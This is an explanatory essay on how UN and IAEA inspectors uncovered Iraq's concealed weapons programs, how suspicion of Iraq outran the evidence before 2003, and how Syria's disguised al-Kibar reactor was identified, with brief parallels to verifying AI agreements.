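Many power reactors run on enriched uranium, so enrichment alone does not prove that a country wants a bomb. Better evidence of intent came on 24 September, when the IAEA's sixth team found documents and microfilm on nuclear weapon design in a building in Baghdad. Iraqi soldiers held the team in the car park and said they could go if they left the papers behind. The inspectors refused, and after four days Iraq let them leave with the documents.

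The inspectors had uncovered the enrichment and the weapon design within about four months of arriving. They were quick partly because calutrons are too big to move without a convoy. They also had satellite pictures, a well-informed source and a united Security Council prepared to threaten force. The biological program needed no machine of that size, and uncovering it took much longer.

### How UNSCOM built its case

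UNSCOM's headquarters had no more than a dozen officers and experts in its first months, according to UNMOVIC. It sent copies of Iraq's declarations to about 60 governments for comment. Some replied with the locations of suspicious sites. From September 1991, UNSCOM could also use an American U-2 spy plane. It chose what the plane photographed and kept the film, but it could only look at secret satellite pictures. A new Information Assessment Unit compared the U-2 photographs with inspectors' findings, reports from defectors and the records of companies that had supplied Iraq before the war.

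Interviewers questioned senior Iraqi scientists repeatedly over several years and pressed them on inconsistencies. Inspectors also looked for gaps in Iraq's declarations. Iraq said that only ten scientists had worked on its biological program, which it described as defensive research. UNSCOM noticed that Iraq's list had top officials and technical staff but no middle managers, and inferred that Iraq was concealing other participants. UNSCOM eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had taken part.

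Iraqi officials tried to work out how much UNSCOM knew, admitted that much and declared the disclosure complete. Over time their declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments. This resemblance did not confirm the assessments, because Iraq had fitted its declarations to what it thought the inspectors knew. The inspectors responded by withholding some of their information, which made this harder to do.

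Iraq also bugged hotel rooms and offices and placed spies in UNSCOM's Baghdad organization. It insisted on 15 hours' notice for helicopter flights, which revealed roughly where a distant inspection would be. After 1992, surprise searches for Scuds and other hidden weapons kept finding nothing, and Tucker gives Iraqi spying as one reason. Spying surely contributed, because inspectors sometimes reached a site that somebody had just cleared. But Iraq had destroyed most of these weapons in the summer of 1991, so there was probably often nothing left to find.

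### Al-Hakam and the missing growth medium

Al-Hakam was a fermentation plant in the desert about 80 kilometers southwest of Baghdad. Iraq said that it had built the place to grow single-cell protein, a microbial product for animal feed. UNSCOM doubted this and gave its reasons in a report of April 1995, which the United Nations (1995) published:

- Iraq said it had meant al-Hakam to be one of the largest such plants in the world, but it could produce no public announcement of the project, and no foreign contractor or supplier had ever been there.
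- Iraq had lied to the supplier of a fermenter about where it would install the machine and who would run it.
- The building for animals had elaborate filters for both incoming and outgoing air. Feeding trials do not need them, but experiments with infectious disease do.
- When inspectors asked for the ventilation plan of the laboratory building, Iraq replied that this particular page had been lost.

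Iraq was also making a bacterial pesticide at al-Hakam. According to Tucker, the machine that dried it produced particles too fine to settle on crops, but about the right size to hang in the air and reach deep into the lungs.

Many inspectors wrongly concluded that al-Hakam could not have made biological agents because it lacked the containment needed to protect workers and the surroundings. They assumed that Iraq would follow Western safety standards. Containment that was too strict for the stated work had been a good reason to suspect the Soviet institutes, but al-Hakam shows that inspectors cannot treat weak containment as a sign of innocence.

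The more damaging evidence came from Iraq's purchases. Microbiologists grow bacteria in a nutrient mixture called growth medium, and hospitals use small amounts of it to identify infections. UNSCOM learned from Western suppliers that an Iraqi government import office had bought an extraordinary quantity in 1988. It then drew up a material balance:

| Growth medium | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Imported by the office in 1988 | Nearly 39,000 kg |
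| Found in storage in Iraq | About 22,000 kg |
| Unaccounted for | About 17,000 kg |
| Used by all Iraqi hospitals, by Iraq's own figures | Less than 200 kg a year |

At that rate, the 1988 imports would have lasted the hospitals about 195 years, although the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five. Even if all the medium the hospitals used from 1988 to 1994 had come from this one purchase, they would have needed less than 1,400 kilograms, leaving more than 15,000 kilograms of the missing medium unexplained.

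Iraq said that the import office had bought the medium for the Ministry of Health and had made a mistake about the amount, but the details did not fit this account. Medium spoils soon after opening, so hospitals buy it in packs of a kilogram or less, but these shipments came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. They included none of the types that hospitals use most, but did include types suitable for growing anthrax and the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin. UNSCOM also had information about further purchases in 1989 and 1990, which made a single mistake less believable. The ministry had also kept buying small packs through its own office. It ordered a few kilograms of two kinds of medium only months after the import office had brought in more than two tons of the same kinds.

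Iraq's account of the missing 17 tons was even weaker. It said it had sent the medium to hospitals in 1989, and rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the Gulf War. This would mean that none had gone to Baghdad or anywhere else that escaped the riots. Iraq had not sent the looted hospitals any replacement, although it still had tons of the same medium in good condition. It produced documents to show that the Health Ministry had received and distributed some of the medium, then conceded that it had "recreated" the documents.

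This evidence ruled out Iraq's explanation but could not show what Iraq had done with the medium, so UNSCOM looked at other purchases. Iraq had bought four machines that could fill weapons or containers with bacteria, and a supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order anthrax strains well suited to weapons. UNSCOM concluded there was a "high risk" that Iraq had produced biological agents. That was a fair reading, since the purchases could not show how much agent Iraq had made or whether it had put any into weapons.

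The method worked because the sellers were outside Iraq and had their own records. (A count of AI chips could likewise start from manufacturers' sales.) Inspecting the plant at al-Hakam had only raised suspicion. By April 1995 UNSCOM had 16 cameras running there and still could not prove what Iraq had used it for.

### The admission of July 1995

Iraq badly wanted the Security Council to lift economic sanctions. France and Russia supported lifting them, but Tucker credits UNSCOM's findings with persuading the Council to keep them. In February, Saddam Hussein and senior officials had discussed the biological file and how Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who then headed UNSCOM, might interpret it, according to the Wilson Center's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Security Council* (1995).

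At the end of May, Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz told Ekeus that Iraq would deal with the biological question in late June if the inspectors declared the chemical, missile and nuclear files closed and the prospects for lifting sanctions looked good. UNSCOM's June report was positive enough for Iraq to go ahead. On 1 July, in a short oral presentation, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological program and made large quantities of two agents at al-Hakam. It denied putting any of them into weapons.

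Iraq produced a written draft later that month. UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had adjusted the figures for agent produced and medium consumed to account for the missing tons. A state that knows the size of the gap in any material balance can work backwards and declare whatever fills it. The inspectors advised Iraq not to submit the declaration, but Iraq submitted it on 4 August.

### Hussein Kamel and the Haidar farm

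Three days later Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and for long periods the head of Iraq's weapons programs, left Baghdad for Jordan. Iraq had been threatening to stop cooperating with the UN unless it saw progress on sanctions by 31 August. Within a week of Kamel's departure it withdrew the threat and invited Ekeus back. Iraq now claimed that Kamel had ordered technical staff to hide information without telling Aziz and other senior figures.

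On 17 August Iraq withdrew the declaration it had submitted 13 days earlier. It admitted it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents shortly before the Gulf War. Iraq now said al-Hakam had produced about 6,000 liters of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 liters of anthrax in 1990. UNSCOM warned that it had not verified any of these figures. In June 1996 UNSCOM demolished al-Hakam with explosives.

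On 20 August Ekeus complained publicly that Iraq had still not handed over a single document. Shortly afterwards, as the team prepared to leave for the airfield, an Iraqi general asked Ekeus to stop on the way at the Haidar farm, which the general said belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, the team found boxes of papers, microfiches, computer disks, videotapes and photographs, along with some prohibited missile parts. The Independent counted 147 boxes. They held well over half a million pages, most of them about the nuclear program.

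Iraq had said for years that it had destroyed all such papers in 1991. It now admitted that in the summer of that year a "high authority" had told the directors of weapons sites to pack their important technical documents and give them to the security services, who left no receipts. UNSCOM called the find one of its biggest breakthroughs but doubted that it was complete. The boxes did not include the headquarters files of the Military Industrialization Corporation, which Kamel had run, or the archives of the Ministry of Defense. UNSCOM also expected many more records of production, suppliers and purchasing networks, and thought it had only a fraction of the biological papers. A separate investigation followed into who had organized the hiding.

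Ekeus and two colleagues met Kamel in Amman on the evening of 22 August. By then Iraq had already disclosed the filled weapons and handed over the boxes, so nothing Kamel told UNSCOM can have prompted either step. Iraq seems to have acted out of fear of what he might say.

UNSCOM/IAEA's *Note for the File* (1995), a record of the three-hour conversation, suggests that Kamel added little about biological weapons. Ekeus mostly stated facts and Kamel agreed. When Kamel said there had been very few biological missile warheads, Ekeus suggested 25, and Kamel said yes. Kamel was more informative on other subjects. He confirmed that Iraq had developed centrifuges, another kind of enrichment machine, at Rashdiyah, a site it had not disclosed. He also said that Saddam's special guards were hiding two missile launchers.

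Kamel got some things wrong or chose to withhold them. He said that work on VX, the most toxic nerve agent known, had stopped after the Iran-Iraq war ended in 1988, but UNSCOM concluded that it had continued until December 1990. He could not remember any flight tests of chemical warheads, but Iraq admitted to three. He also denied that Iraq had started a crash program in 1990 to make a bomb from reactor fuel, although the Iraqi government had just disclosed it. He dismissed as a joke the idea that he had hidden the boxes at his farm.

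Most importantly, he told them, "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed," and said he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself. He said Iraq still had blueprints and molds for making missiles, but no missiles.

### What inspectors had established before the defection

Popular accounts often give Kamel the credit for exposing Iraq's biological weapons. By the time he left, UNSCOM had already shown that Iraq's explanations were false, and Iraq had admitted to an offensive program five weeks earlier. The defection mattered for different reasons in each area:

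| Area | Known before 7 August 1995 | Disclosed or found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | An offensive program and production at al-Hakam | Filled bombs and warheads, more agents and more sites |
| Chemical | A large program, with only small amounts of VX | Industrial production of VX and more types of weapon |
| Missiles | Imported Scuds and Iraq's modifications of them | Home-built engines, false destruction figures and designs for a range of 3,000 kilometers |
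| Nuclear | Enrichment and bomb design, both found in 1991 | The crash program and most of the farm documents |

UNSCOM later gave itself a little too much credit. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) of 17 December, the disclosures about biological weapons and VX "confirmed what the Commission had for a considerable time believed". That is reasonable for biological weapons. But in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) of 20 June, UNSCOM had told the Security Council that it had a good overall picture of the chemical program, had essentially finished accounting for the missiles, and expected the remaining questions to make no real difference.

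VX shows how this happened. In April UNSCOM could not account for ingredients sufficient to make at least 200 tons of it, a gap much like the one in the growth medium. Iraq said that it had made only 260 kilograms, failed to keep the agent stable and thrown the ingredients away. It then showed inspectors the pits where it had buried one of the ingredients. The inspectors became less worried after finding the chemical there, in pits of roughly the right size. The farm documents contradicted the rest of Iraq's story. From these documents, UNSCOM concluded that VX work had begun by May 1985 and reached an industrial scale, and that Iraq had solved the storage problem. In November Iraq raised its figure to 3.3 tonnes but still said that the program had ended because of poor stability.

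Iraq's partial admissions about its chemical weapons probably deceived inspectors better than its outright denial of a biological weapons program did. Any solid evidence of a biological program would expose that denial as a lie. But Iraq had admitted a great deal about its chemical weapons, and inspectors had spent two years destroying more than 28,000 munitions. The remaining gaps in Iraq's account looked like poor record-keeping, and inspectors under pressure to finish had reason to see them that way.

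The new documents showed much more about what Iraq had made than about what had become of it. In November 1995 Iraq offered UNSCOM the personal diary of a junior military engineer, which described the destruction of some chemical and biological bombs in 1991. Ekeus welcomed it as possible evidence, pending authentication. But Iraq still could not give definite figures for the biological agents and munitions it had produced, filled and destroyed. UNSCOM told the Security Council in December that without these figures it could not draw up a material balance or give any assurance that the weapons were gone.

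## Investigating Iraq's concealment itself, and the error of 2003

The boxes at the Haidar farm showed that Iraq had run a large hiding operation for four years, undetected by UNSCOM. UNSCOM conceded in its *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999) that until then it had reached many of its favorable conclusions by taking Iraq's declarations at face value. In 1996 it began to investigate the hiding operation itself. If inspectors could learn who moved the material, on whose orders and in which trucks, they might find whatever was left, or at least satisfy themselves that the hiding had stopped.

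They had some reason to think it had not. In November 1995, three months after the farm papers were found, UNSCOM learned that Iraq had secretly tried to buy foreign guidance equipment for banned missiles. UNSCOM cited this attempt in a June 1998 briefing to the Security Council, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* (2008). The farm papers also included a report from al-Atheer, the bomb-design center. In April 1991 a high-level committee had told the staff there to remove evidence, hide documents, alter the buildings, prepare cover stories and hold mock inspections.

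### The organizations UNSCOM suspected

Iraq still blamed Hussein Kamel for the concealment. It said that two officers from his own guard had helped him and that his girlfriend had told the government about the boxes the day before the handover. In August 1996 Iraq admitted that it had invented the story about the girlfriend to keep inspectors away from the security services, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996).

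The farm's manager said that the Special Security Organization, one of Iraq's main security agencies, had known about the boxes for ten days before UNSCOM saw them. Aerial photographs from 26 July 1995 showed about ten shipping containers at the farm. Iraq said they were for the potato harvest, but no such containers appeared in photographs from other years, and they were gone by 9 August. UNSCOM suspected that security officers had spent the next ten days deciding which papers to hand over and which to keep. In another June 1998 briefing, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Documents* (2008), UNSCOM admitted that its evidence for this was not strong.

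UNSCOM also worked out what a hiding operation would need. Somebody had to buy parts abroad through front companies, as Iraq's General Intelligence Service had done in the 1980s, and somebody had to move cargo discreetly. Photographs from 1991 showed vehicles of the Special Republican Guard, the force that protected the regime, carrying nuclear equipment. A major in the Guard had hidden tools and missile engine parts at his villa near Baghdad from July 1991 until March 1992. UNSCOM thought the Special Security Organization directed the whole operation. Iraq had declared ten vehicles at al-Alam in July 1991, but more than 100 had gathered there, and inspectors could find no record of them. The organization's convoys could pass through checkpoints without papers, which would explain why there was none.

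All this was good evidence about the years before August 1995, but it could not show whether these organizations were still hiding anything. They also guarded Saddam Hussein, so they would have turned foreigners away from their barracks even if they had nothing to hide.

### The inspections of 1996 to 1998

A surprise inspection could be useful even if the team found nothing. If a site held something forbidden, the people guarding it would probably move it when inspectors appeared at the gate, and the U-2 overhead could photograph the trucks. UNSCOM therefore sent teams to sites belonging to the Guard and the security agencies, and watched what happened nearby while Iraq kept the teams waiting.

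In June 1996 Iraq barred a team of inspectors from four of the six sites they wanted to enter. The Security Council demanded access on 12 June, and Iraq refused again the next day. During the standoffs the U-2 photographed vehicles moving at security sites next to presidential areas, and UNSCOM judged that the movements were related to concealment.

Rolf Ekeus then went to Baghdad and agreed on special procedures for sensitive sites, a form of managed access. A new team set out in July, but Iraq stopped it twice on the road because the route crossed a presidential area. The inspectors reached their destination on 21 July and found a transport and communications site of the Special Republican Guard. Iraqi officials conceded that some vehicle movements nearby might have looked suspicious, but said the trucks had been carrying concrete pillars about the size and shape of Scud missiles. UNSCOM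 asked to see the pillars. In August Iraq refused to show them, delayed another visit to the site while at least two vehicles drove away, and declared the subject closed.

UNSCOM met the same behavior in 1997, when it regularly found files missing, rooms emptied and computers wiped. Access improved briefly after UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated a new agreement with Iraq in February 1998. Inspectors entered every site they asked to enter, including the Ministry of Defense, and UNSCOM (1998) reported that revised procedures for sensitive sites had worked well.

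The investigation's best finds were documents. In March 1998 inspectors obtained the record of a February 1993 meeting at a factory that had made missile launchers. Iraq had told UNSCOM that the factory gave up all its papers for destruction by October 1991. But at the meeting, the staff had agreed to move some papers to "alternative sites" and destroy others. In July 1998 inspectors found a paper at Air Force headquarters showing that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Iraqi officials took the paper from the chief inspector and did not hand it over until inspections resumed in late 2002.

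These documents proved that Iraq was still giving false accounts of its past, but the inspections found no hidden weapons. In June 1998 UNSCOM told the Security Council that the inspections had been inconclusive and had come at "a considerable political cost".

### Iraq's answer

On 2 June 1998, Amir al-Saadi, an adviser to the Iraqi presidency, replied to what he called the "concealment theory". His statement appears in the *Presentation of the Delegation of the Republic of Iraq* (Al-Sahaf, Al-Saadi and al-Qaysi, 1998). He said the government learned only when Kamel defected that he and a few others had kept documents and materials, and that it then handed everything over and ordered its staff to cooperate. According to al-Saadi, UNSCOM responded by creating a special section to look for concealment, which poisoned relations and provoked one crisis after another at sites that mattered to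 Iraq's security and dignity.

Al-Saadi then said the section had claimed that Iraq was hiding up to 25 missiles, one or two launchers, two nuclear devices without their cores and perhaps an imported nuclear bomb. He said the IAEA had acted on the section's information and searched farms, a church and a monastery against its own better judgment. The section had found nothing, he said, though it had also followed up every lead from foreign intelligence services.

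The first part of this was untrue. The instructions to al-Atheer had come from a committee, and Iraq had told UNSCOM about another high-level committee, under Tariq Aziz, that dealt with the hidden weapons from 30 June 1991. The second part was largely right, as the world learned five years later, but inspectors had little reason to believe it because the same officials had made so many false statements.

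In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq was keeping banned items or certify that it had disarmed. UNSCOM refused, because the Security Council had told Iraq to disclose and UNSCOM to verify, and Iraq controlled most of the information. This division of duties was sensible, since a state could otherwise pass inspection just by hiding things well. But it only justified UNSCOM in saying that it could not verify Iraq's claim, not in concluding that Iraq still had weapons.

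### The dispute over intelligence

Many governments gave UNSCOM information about Iraq's purchases and hiding places only because it kept the information confidential. A 1998 forum report from the Washington Institute says that UNSCOM accepted intelligence from any UN member willing to provide it, including Israel. The forum took place after Scott Ritter, an American inspector prominent in the concealment investigation, resigned. The report defends Ritter against suspicion that he leaked American secrets to Israel, and says that UNSCOM's chairman had authorized how inspectors handled such material.

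In September 1996 Iraq's foreign minister alleged that the United States was using UNSCOM to collect military intelligence. Ekeus called the allegation baseless. On 29 October 1997 Aziz renewed the complaint in a letter about American staff and others who he said carried out American policy within UNSCOM. Hamdoon (1997) passed it to the Security Council in *Letter dated 29 October 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*. Iraq also set conditions on its cooperation that UNSCOM would not accept, and inspectors could not resume monitoring until 22 November.

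The concealment investigation made this problem much worse. To find hidden missiles, UNSCOM had to learn which units guarded the presidential sites, how they communicated and where they sent convoys when alarmed. Any government planning to bomb or overthrow the regime would have wanted the same information.

In mid-December 1998 Butler reported that Iraq was not cooperating. The inspectors left, and American and British forces attacked Iraq for four days. Iraq then refused to let UNSCOM return, according to IPS's *Disarmament Report Gives Push to Monitoring Work* (1999). Early in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations as cover for eavesdropping on Iraqi communications. Iraq had complained of spying partly to obstruct inspections, but after these reports few people could dismiss the complaint as baseless. At the end of that year the Security Council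 replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, which hired its inspectors as UN employees instead of borrowing them from governments.

The monitoring system, which had covered more than 300 sites, also ended when the inspectors left. The United Nations (2006) judged that this system had essentially kept Iraq from reviving its programs while inspectors were in the country. For four years after they left, governments had to rely mostly on the questions UNSCOM had not resolved.

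### How suspicion became a conclusion

Some inspectors had already gone beyond saying they could not verify Iraq's claims. In the briefing on documents, UNSCOM told the Security Council that the question was not whether Iraq still had documents but "how much does it hold back". The Washington Institute's report on the 1998 forum presents detailed intelligence that Iraq had three nuclear weapons complete except for their cores, and the belief that it had 5 to 12 missiles in pieces at scattered hiding places. Ritter's side took the Air Force paper to suggest that Iraq might still have several thousand bombs and 700 tons of chemical agent.

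The same report says that Iraq changed its hiding arrangements every 30 days, so any delay could make an inspection futile. On this view, an empty building was no evidence against the theory that Iraq was hiding weapons, because Iraq could always have moved them just before inspectors arrived. A former UNSCOM official argued similarly in Dawn before the war that the lack of discoveries after 1995 "really meant they were hiding things better".

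Governments had little newer evidence to correct this. The Carnegie Endowment found that all estimates of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons started from what UNSCOM could not account for in 1998. Such a gap shows only that the records are incomplete, because it is the same size whether Iraq had kept the missing weapons, destroyed them without witnesses, lost them in the war or miscounted them. The IAEA also could not verify some of Iraq's claims about destruction, but it reported in 1999 that it had found no indication that Iraq had nuclear weapons or a practical ability to make material for them.

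Inspections resumed in November 2002. On 7 December Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages saying it had no current weapons programs, and senior American officials quickly rejected it. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Historians disagree about how much the weapons mattered to that decision. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, describes one school that thinks the weapons were the main reason and another that emphasizes the wish to preserve American dominance.

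The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no stockpiles. Charles Duelfer, who led it from 2004, wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) that Iraq had "no militarily significant stocks" of chemical or biological agents when Baghdad fell, though it had a limited number of missiles that exceeded the permitted range. The group's first leader, David Kay, had confronted the trucks full of calutrons as an IAEA inspector in 1991. He too had expected to find weapons, and told Congress that almost everyone had been wrong.

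The suspicion about Saddam's intentions was better founded. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he had tried to preserve the ability to rebuild the weapons while working to get sanctions lifted, which is very different from still having them.

### Why a state without weapons obstructed inspectors

The best explanation of Iraq's behavior starts with its earlier lies. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo who has studied Iraqi records and the papers of officials on both sides, argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) that the leadership could not find a safe amount to reveal. Each new admission proved that it had been lying and made relief from sanctions less likely, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place.

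Braut-Hegghammer's lecture *Cheaters Dilemma* (2023) describes how this affected Iraq's July 1995 admission about its biological program. Aziz wanted to confess. Kamel objected that Iraq had hidden the biological weapons within its chemical declarations, so a confession would make UNSCOM reopen every file. They compromised by confessing to the program but denying that Iraq had filled any weapons. The denial was hard to believe, because a state has little reason to make thousands of liters of anthrax and leave it in tanks.

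Officials also feared punishment for past crimes. Iraq had tested biological weapons on political prisoners, and officials mentioned the Nuremberg trials when they discussed disclosure among themselves. The security services had carried out much of the secret destruction in 1991, so Iraq could not give a full account of it without exposing them. When inspectors asked why Iraq had destroyed the weapons secretly, several officials independently said they had expected an attack if they admitted to having more.

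Saddam was also concerned about Iran. As early as 1992, some UN inspectors privately told Washington and London that Iraq no longer threatened its neighbors with these weapons and might be obstructing inspections to avoid looking weak. Investigators reached much the same view after 2003. It is hard to say how much this motive mattered, because Iraq kept declaring in public that it had no such weapons, which would have weakened any deterrent, though Saddam may have been content for Iran to doubt those denials.

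Iraq had little assurance that honesty would be rewarded, which *Sanctions with Inspectors* calls the main obstacle to full disclosure. According to the Washington Institute's *Dismantling Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1997), the United States wanted to keep the oil embargo until Iraq complied with every relevant UN resolution, including those unrelated to weapons.

Even when Saddam ordered cooperation, he did not always get it. Ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to believe the order was genuine. Some employees hid valuable papers, including centrifuge designs, in their own gardens, hoping to profit from them or waiting for the regime to fall. An inspector who dug up such a design would naturally have blamed the government, even though it had in some cases ordered staff to hand such documents over.

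Innocent precautions could also look like concealment. In late 2002 Iraqi officials told staff never to mention nerve gas in their communications. Iraq had no nerve gas, and the officials were afraid that a stray remark would give the Americans a pretext for war. But inspectors took such efforts to tidy up as signs that Iraq was removing evidence.

The CIA had considered some of these motives. In October 1991 it judged that Iraq was resisting inspection more to preserve its future options than to avoid exposing past misconduct. That judgment was reasonable at the time, since Iraqi soldiers had fired over inspectors' heads only months earlier, but Braut-Hegghammer finds that nobody seriously reconsidered it later. In a 2006 review of its own mistakes, which the National Security Archive (2012) obtained, the CIA faulted analysts for not looking at events through an "Iraqi prism". It also acknowledged,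 in a passage that Time quotes, that once a party has proved an effective deceiver, that knowledge strongly affects how analysts interpret everything else it does.

### How much obstruction should change an estimate

Probability theory helps explain the mistake. Obstruction is evidence of hidden weapons only to the extent that a state with weapons is more likely to obstruct than a state without them. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

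Suppose an analyst thinks a state is equally likely to have kept its weapons or destroyed them, so the odds are 1 to 1, and that a state with weapons would obstruct inspectors 95 percent of the time. If the analyst thinks a state without weapons would obstruct them only 20 percent of the time, obstruction multiplies the odds of weapons by 95/20, or 4.75, and raises the probability from 50 to 83 percent. But a secretive state with old crimes to hide and a leader who fears assassination might obstruct inspectors 85 percent of the time even if it had no weapons. Obstruction then multiplies the odds by 95/85, or about 1.12, and raises the probability only to 53 percent.

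Repeated roadblocks add less evidence than they seem to, because a single standing order from the palace could explain all of them. If ten roadblocks were independent evidence, each would multiply the odds by 1.12, and together they would bring the probability to about 75 percent. If one order explains them all, each roadblock after the first few mostly confirms that the order is still in force.

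The analyst should also count the searches that found nothing. Suppose inspectors would have had a 50 percent chance of finding at least one weapon over several years if any existed. Finding none halves the odds that Iraq had weapons, which leaves a probability of about 36 percent after also accounting for the obstruction. If obstruction had cut the inspectors' chance of success to 20 percent, the probability would be 47 percent. The former official who wrote in *Dawn* was wrong to treat an unsuccessful search as evidence of weapons. Such a search may be very weak evidence that there are none, but it cannot make weapons more likely, because a search is at least as likely to fail when there is nothing to find.

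By the same reasoning, UNSCOM was right about the growth medium in 1995. A state without a biological weapons program would very rarely import 39 tons of it in one year and then forge papers to explain where it went. If 60 percent of states with such a program would do this, and 2 percent of states without one, the evidence multiplies the odds of a program by 30 and raises its probability from 50 to 97 percent. The best evidence in Iraq consisted of purchases, equipment and samples that were hard to explain without a weapons program.

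Obstructing inspectors can still violate an agreement, whatever the state is hiding. The Security Council had ordered Iraq to open its sites, so it could condemn a refusal without knowing what was inside. An AI agreement would need its own rules for such refusals, because a government might keep inspectors out of a military data center to protect secrets unrelated to forbidden training.

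## Identifying Syria's disguised reactor and proving what it was

Syria also obstructed inspectors for years, but unlike Iraq in 2003, it had something large to hide. On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a plain, square building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. American officials said the following April that it had been a nuclear reactor, while Syria said it had been a non-nuclear military building. By the time IAEA inspectors arrived, Syria had carried off much of the wreckage and buried the rest.

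### What the reactor needed and how Syria hid it

The IAEA's main account of the evidence, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), sets out the allegation that Syria, with North Korean help, had built a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor similar to North Korea's own at Yongbyon.

Such a reactor can run on natural uranium, so a state that builds one doesn't need an enrichment plant. When an atom of uranium-235 splits, it releases fast neutrons, which seldom split another atom unless something slows them first. Blocks of very pure graphite slow them without absorbing many. The uranium sits in metal-clad rods in channels through the graphite, and a gas, usually carbon dioxide, carries heat away from the rods. Some neutrons enter atoms of uranium-238, the much more common isotope, and turn them into plutonium. The operators later remove the rods,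 leave them in a pond until they are less radioactive, and dissolve them in a separate reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium, which can be used in a bomb.

The IAEA estimated that al-Kibar could have produced 25 megawatts of heat or more. A reactor of this type makes about 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt of heat per day. If al-Kibar ran at 25 megawatts for 80 percent of the year, or 292 days, it would make 25 × 292 × 0.9 grams, or about 6.6 kilograms. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, and a good designer can use less, so al-Kibar could have supplied roughly one bomb a year.

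A reactor of this size is hard to disguise, and Syria took trouble over every part of it.

| What the reactor needed | What Syria did |
|---|---|
| A tall central hall with lower rooms around it | Put much of the building underground and added walls and roof sections that hid its outline |
| A great deal of cooling water | Pumped it from the Euphrates, with no cooling tower, and later said the pumps served a civilian water treatment plant |
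| Electricity for pumps and gas blowers | Buried the high-voltage equipment |
| Protection from attack | Did without the heavy fences and visible air defenses that usually mark an important site |
| Graphite, pumps and shielding material | Gave civilian reasons for the purchases |

The missing defenses come from satellite analysis that David Albright and Paul Brannan published in May 2008, and the rest from the IAEA. Yongbyon had a cooling tower, and its plume of steam was easy to see from space. Al-Kibar's pump house looked like any other on the Euphrates. Iraq had misled Western analysts in a similar way at Tarmiya, with an underground power cable and no fence. (A hidden data center would also need a large power supply and a way to get rid of heat.)

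### How intelligence agencies identified the building

American intelligence officials said at a background briefing on 24 April 2008 that they had suspected for years that Syria and North Korea were cooperating on something nuclear. By 2005 their information pointed to the Deir ez-Zor region, but not to a particular place or purpose. They searched satellite pictures of the region and found the building, which by then had its outer walls and roof. They could see no large power supply, ventilation or cooling system, and could not tell what the building was for.

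In the spring of 2007 the officials obtained photographs taken on the ground, inside and outside the building, at several stages of construction. The photographs showed the steel reactor vessel before workers encased it in concrete, and the top of the reactor, where the openings for fuel and control rods were arranged in much the same pattern as at Yongbyon. The officials then had high confidence that the building was a reactor.

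They did not say where the photographs came from. President George W. Bush later wrote in a memoir that a foreign intelligence partner had supplied them. Two press reports give more detail, and both trace the decisive evidence to a Syrian official's computer. *Der Spiegel* reported in 2009 that Israeli agents had copied an official's laptop in a London hotel in late 2006. David Makovsky wrote in *The New Yorker* in 2012 that Israeli agents had broken into the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, in March 2007 and copied the computer there. Neither government has published an account of how it got the pictures, so the London and Vienna stories remain unconfirmed.

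Satellites had photographed the site throughout. The IAEA later used commercial pictures from 2001 to 2007 to measure the building and compare it with Yongbyon. But Syria covers about 185,000 square kilometers, and before 2007 nobody outside the project had a reason to measure that building. Archived images are much better for checking a suspicion about a known place than for finding the place.

American analysts were less sure what the reactor was for. They had low confidence that Syria had a nuclear weapons program, because they had not found a reprocessing plant or any work on bombs. But the reactor was poorly suited to civilian use, since it was not set up to generate electricity and stood in the desert far from any university or laboratory.

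Neither Israel nor the United States told the IAEA about the reactor before the strike. In its 2011 report, the agency regretted this, and also that Israel used force before inspectors could establish the facts. An inspection in the summer of 2007 might have settled the question in a day, if Syria had allowed one. Israel presumably thought Syria would refuse, or would use the delay to load fuel, after which bombing the reactor could have spread radioactive material.

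### Clearing the site

Syria cleared the site in about seven weeks. Satellite pictures from another government showed workers recovering equipment from the ruins. Covers over parts of the building may have hidden what they were taking. The workers then demolished and buried what remained, and had leveled the ground by the end of October 2007. Syria later put up a new building on the spot.

Syria also altered the water system. Before the bombing, a pipe ran from the building back to the Euphrates, downstream of the pump house, as a reactor needs to return its cooling water. Afterwards Syria removed sections of that pipe and laid a large new one from the site's pumps to the water treatment plant, about five kilometers away. Without older satellite pictures, inspectors would have seen only pumps that served a civilian plant, as Syria said. Those pictures showed no such connection before the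 strike. UNSCOM had exposed Iraq's false story about the missile launchers at Bismayah in the same way.

Inspectors visited al-Kibar once, in June 2008, nine months after the bombing. Syria did not let them visit three other places that governments had linked to the reactor. In November the IAEA reported that satellite pictures showed landscaping at all three, and the removal of large containers, soon after the agency had asked for access.

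For the next three years, the IAEA kept asking for construction records, access to the debris and salvaged equipment, and a second visit. Syria replied that the sites were military, not nuclear, so it did not have to provide more information. The agency answered that Syria's safeguards agreement made no exception for military sites and offered managed access, but Syria did not accept the offer.

### What the inspectors could still prove

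Syria had failed to remove one piece of physical evidence from the site. Environmental samples taken during the June 2008 visit contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Uranium occurs in ordinary soil, but not in this form.

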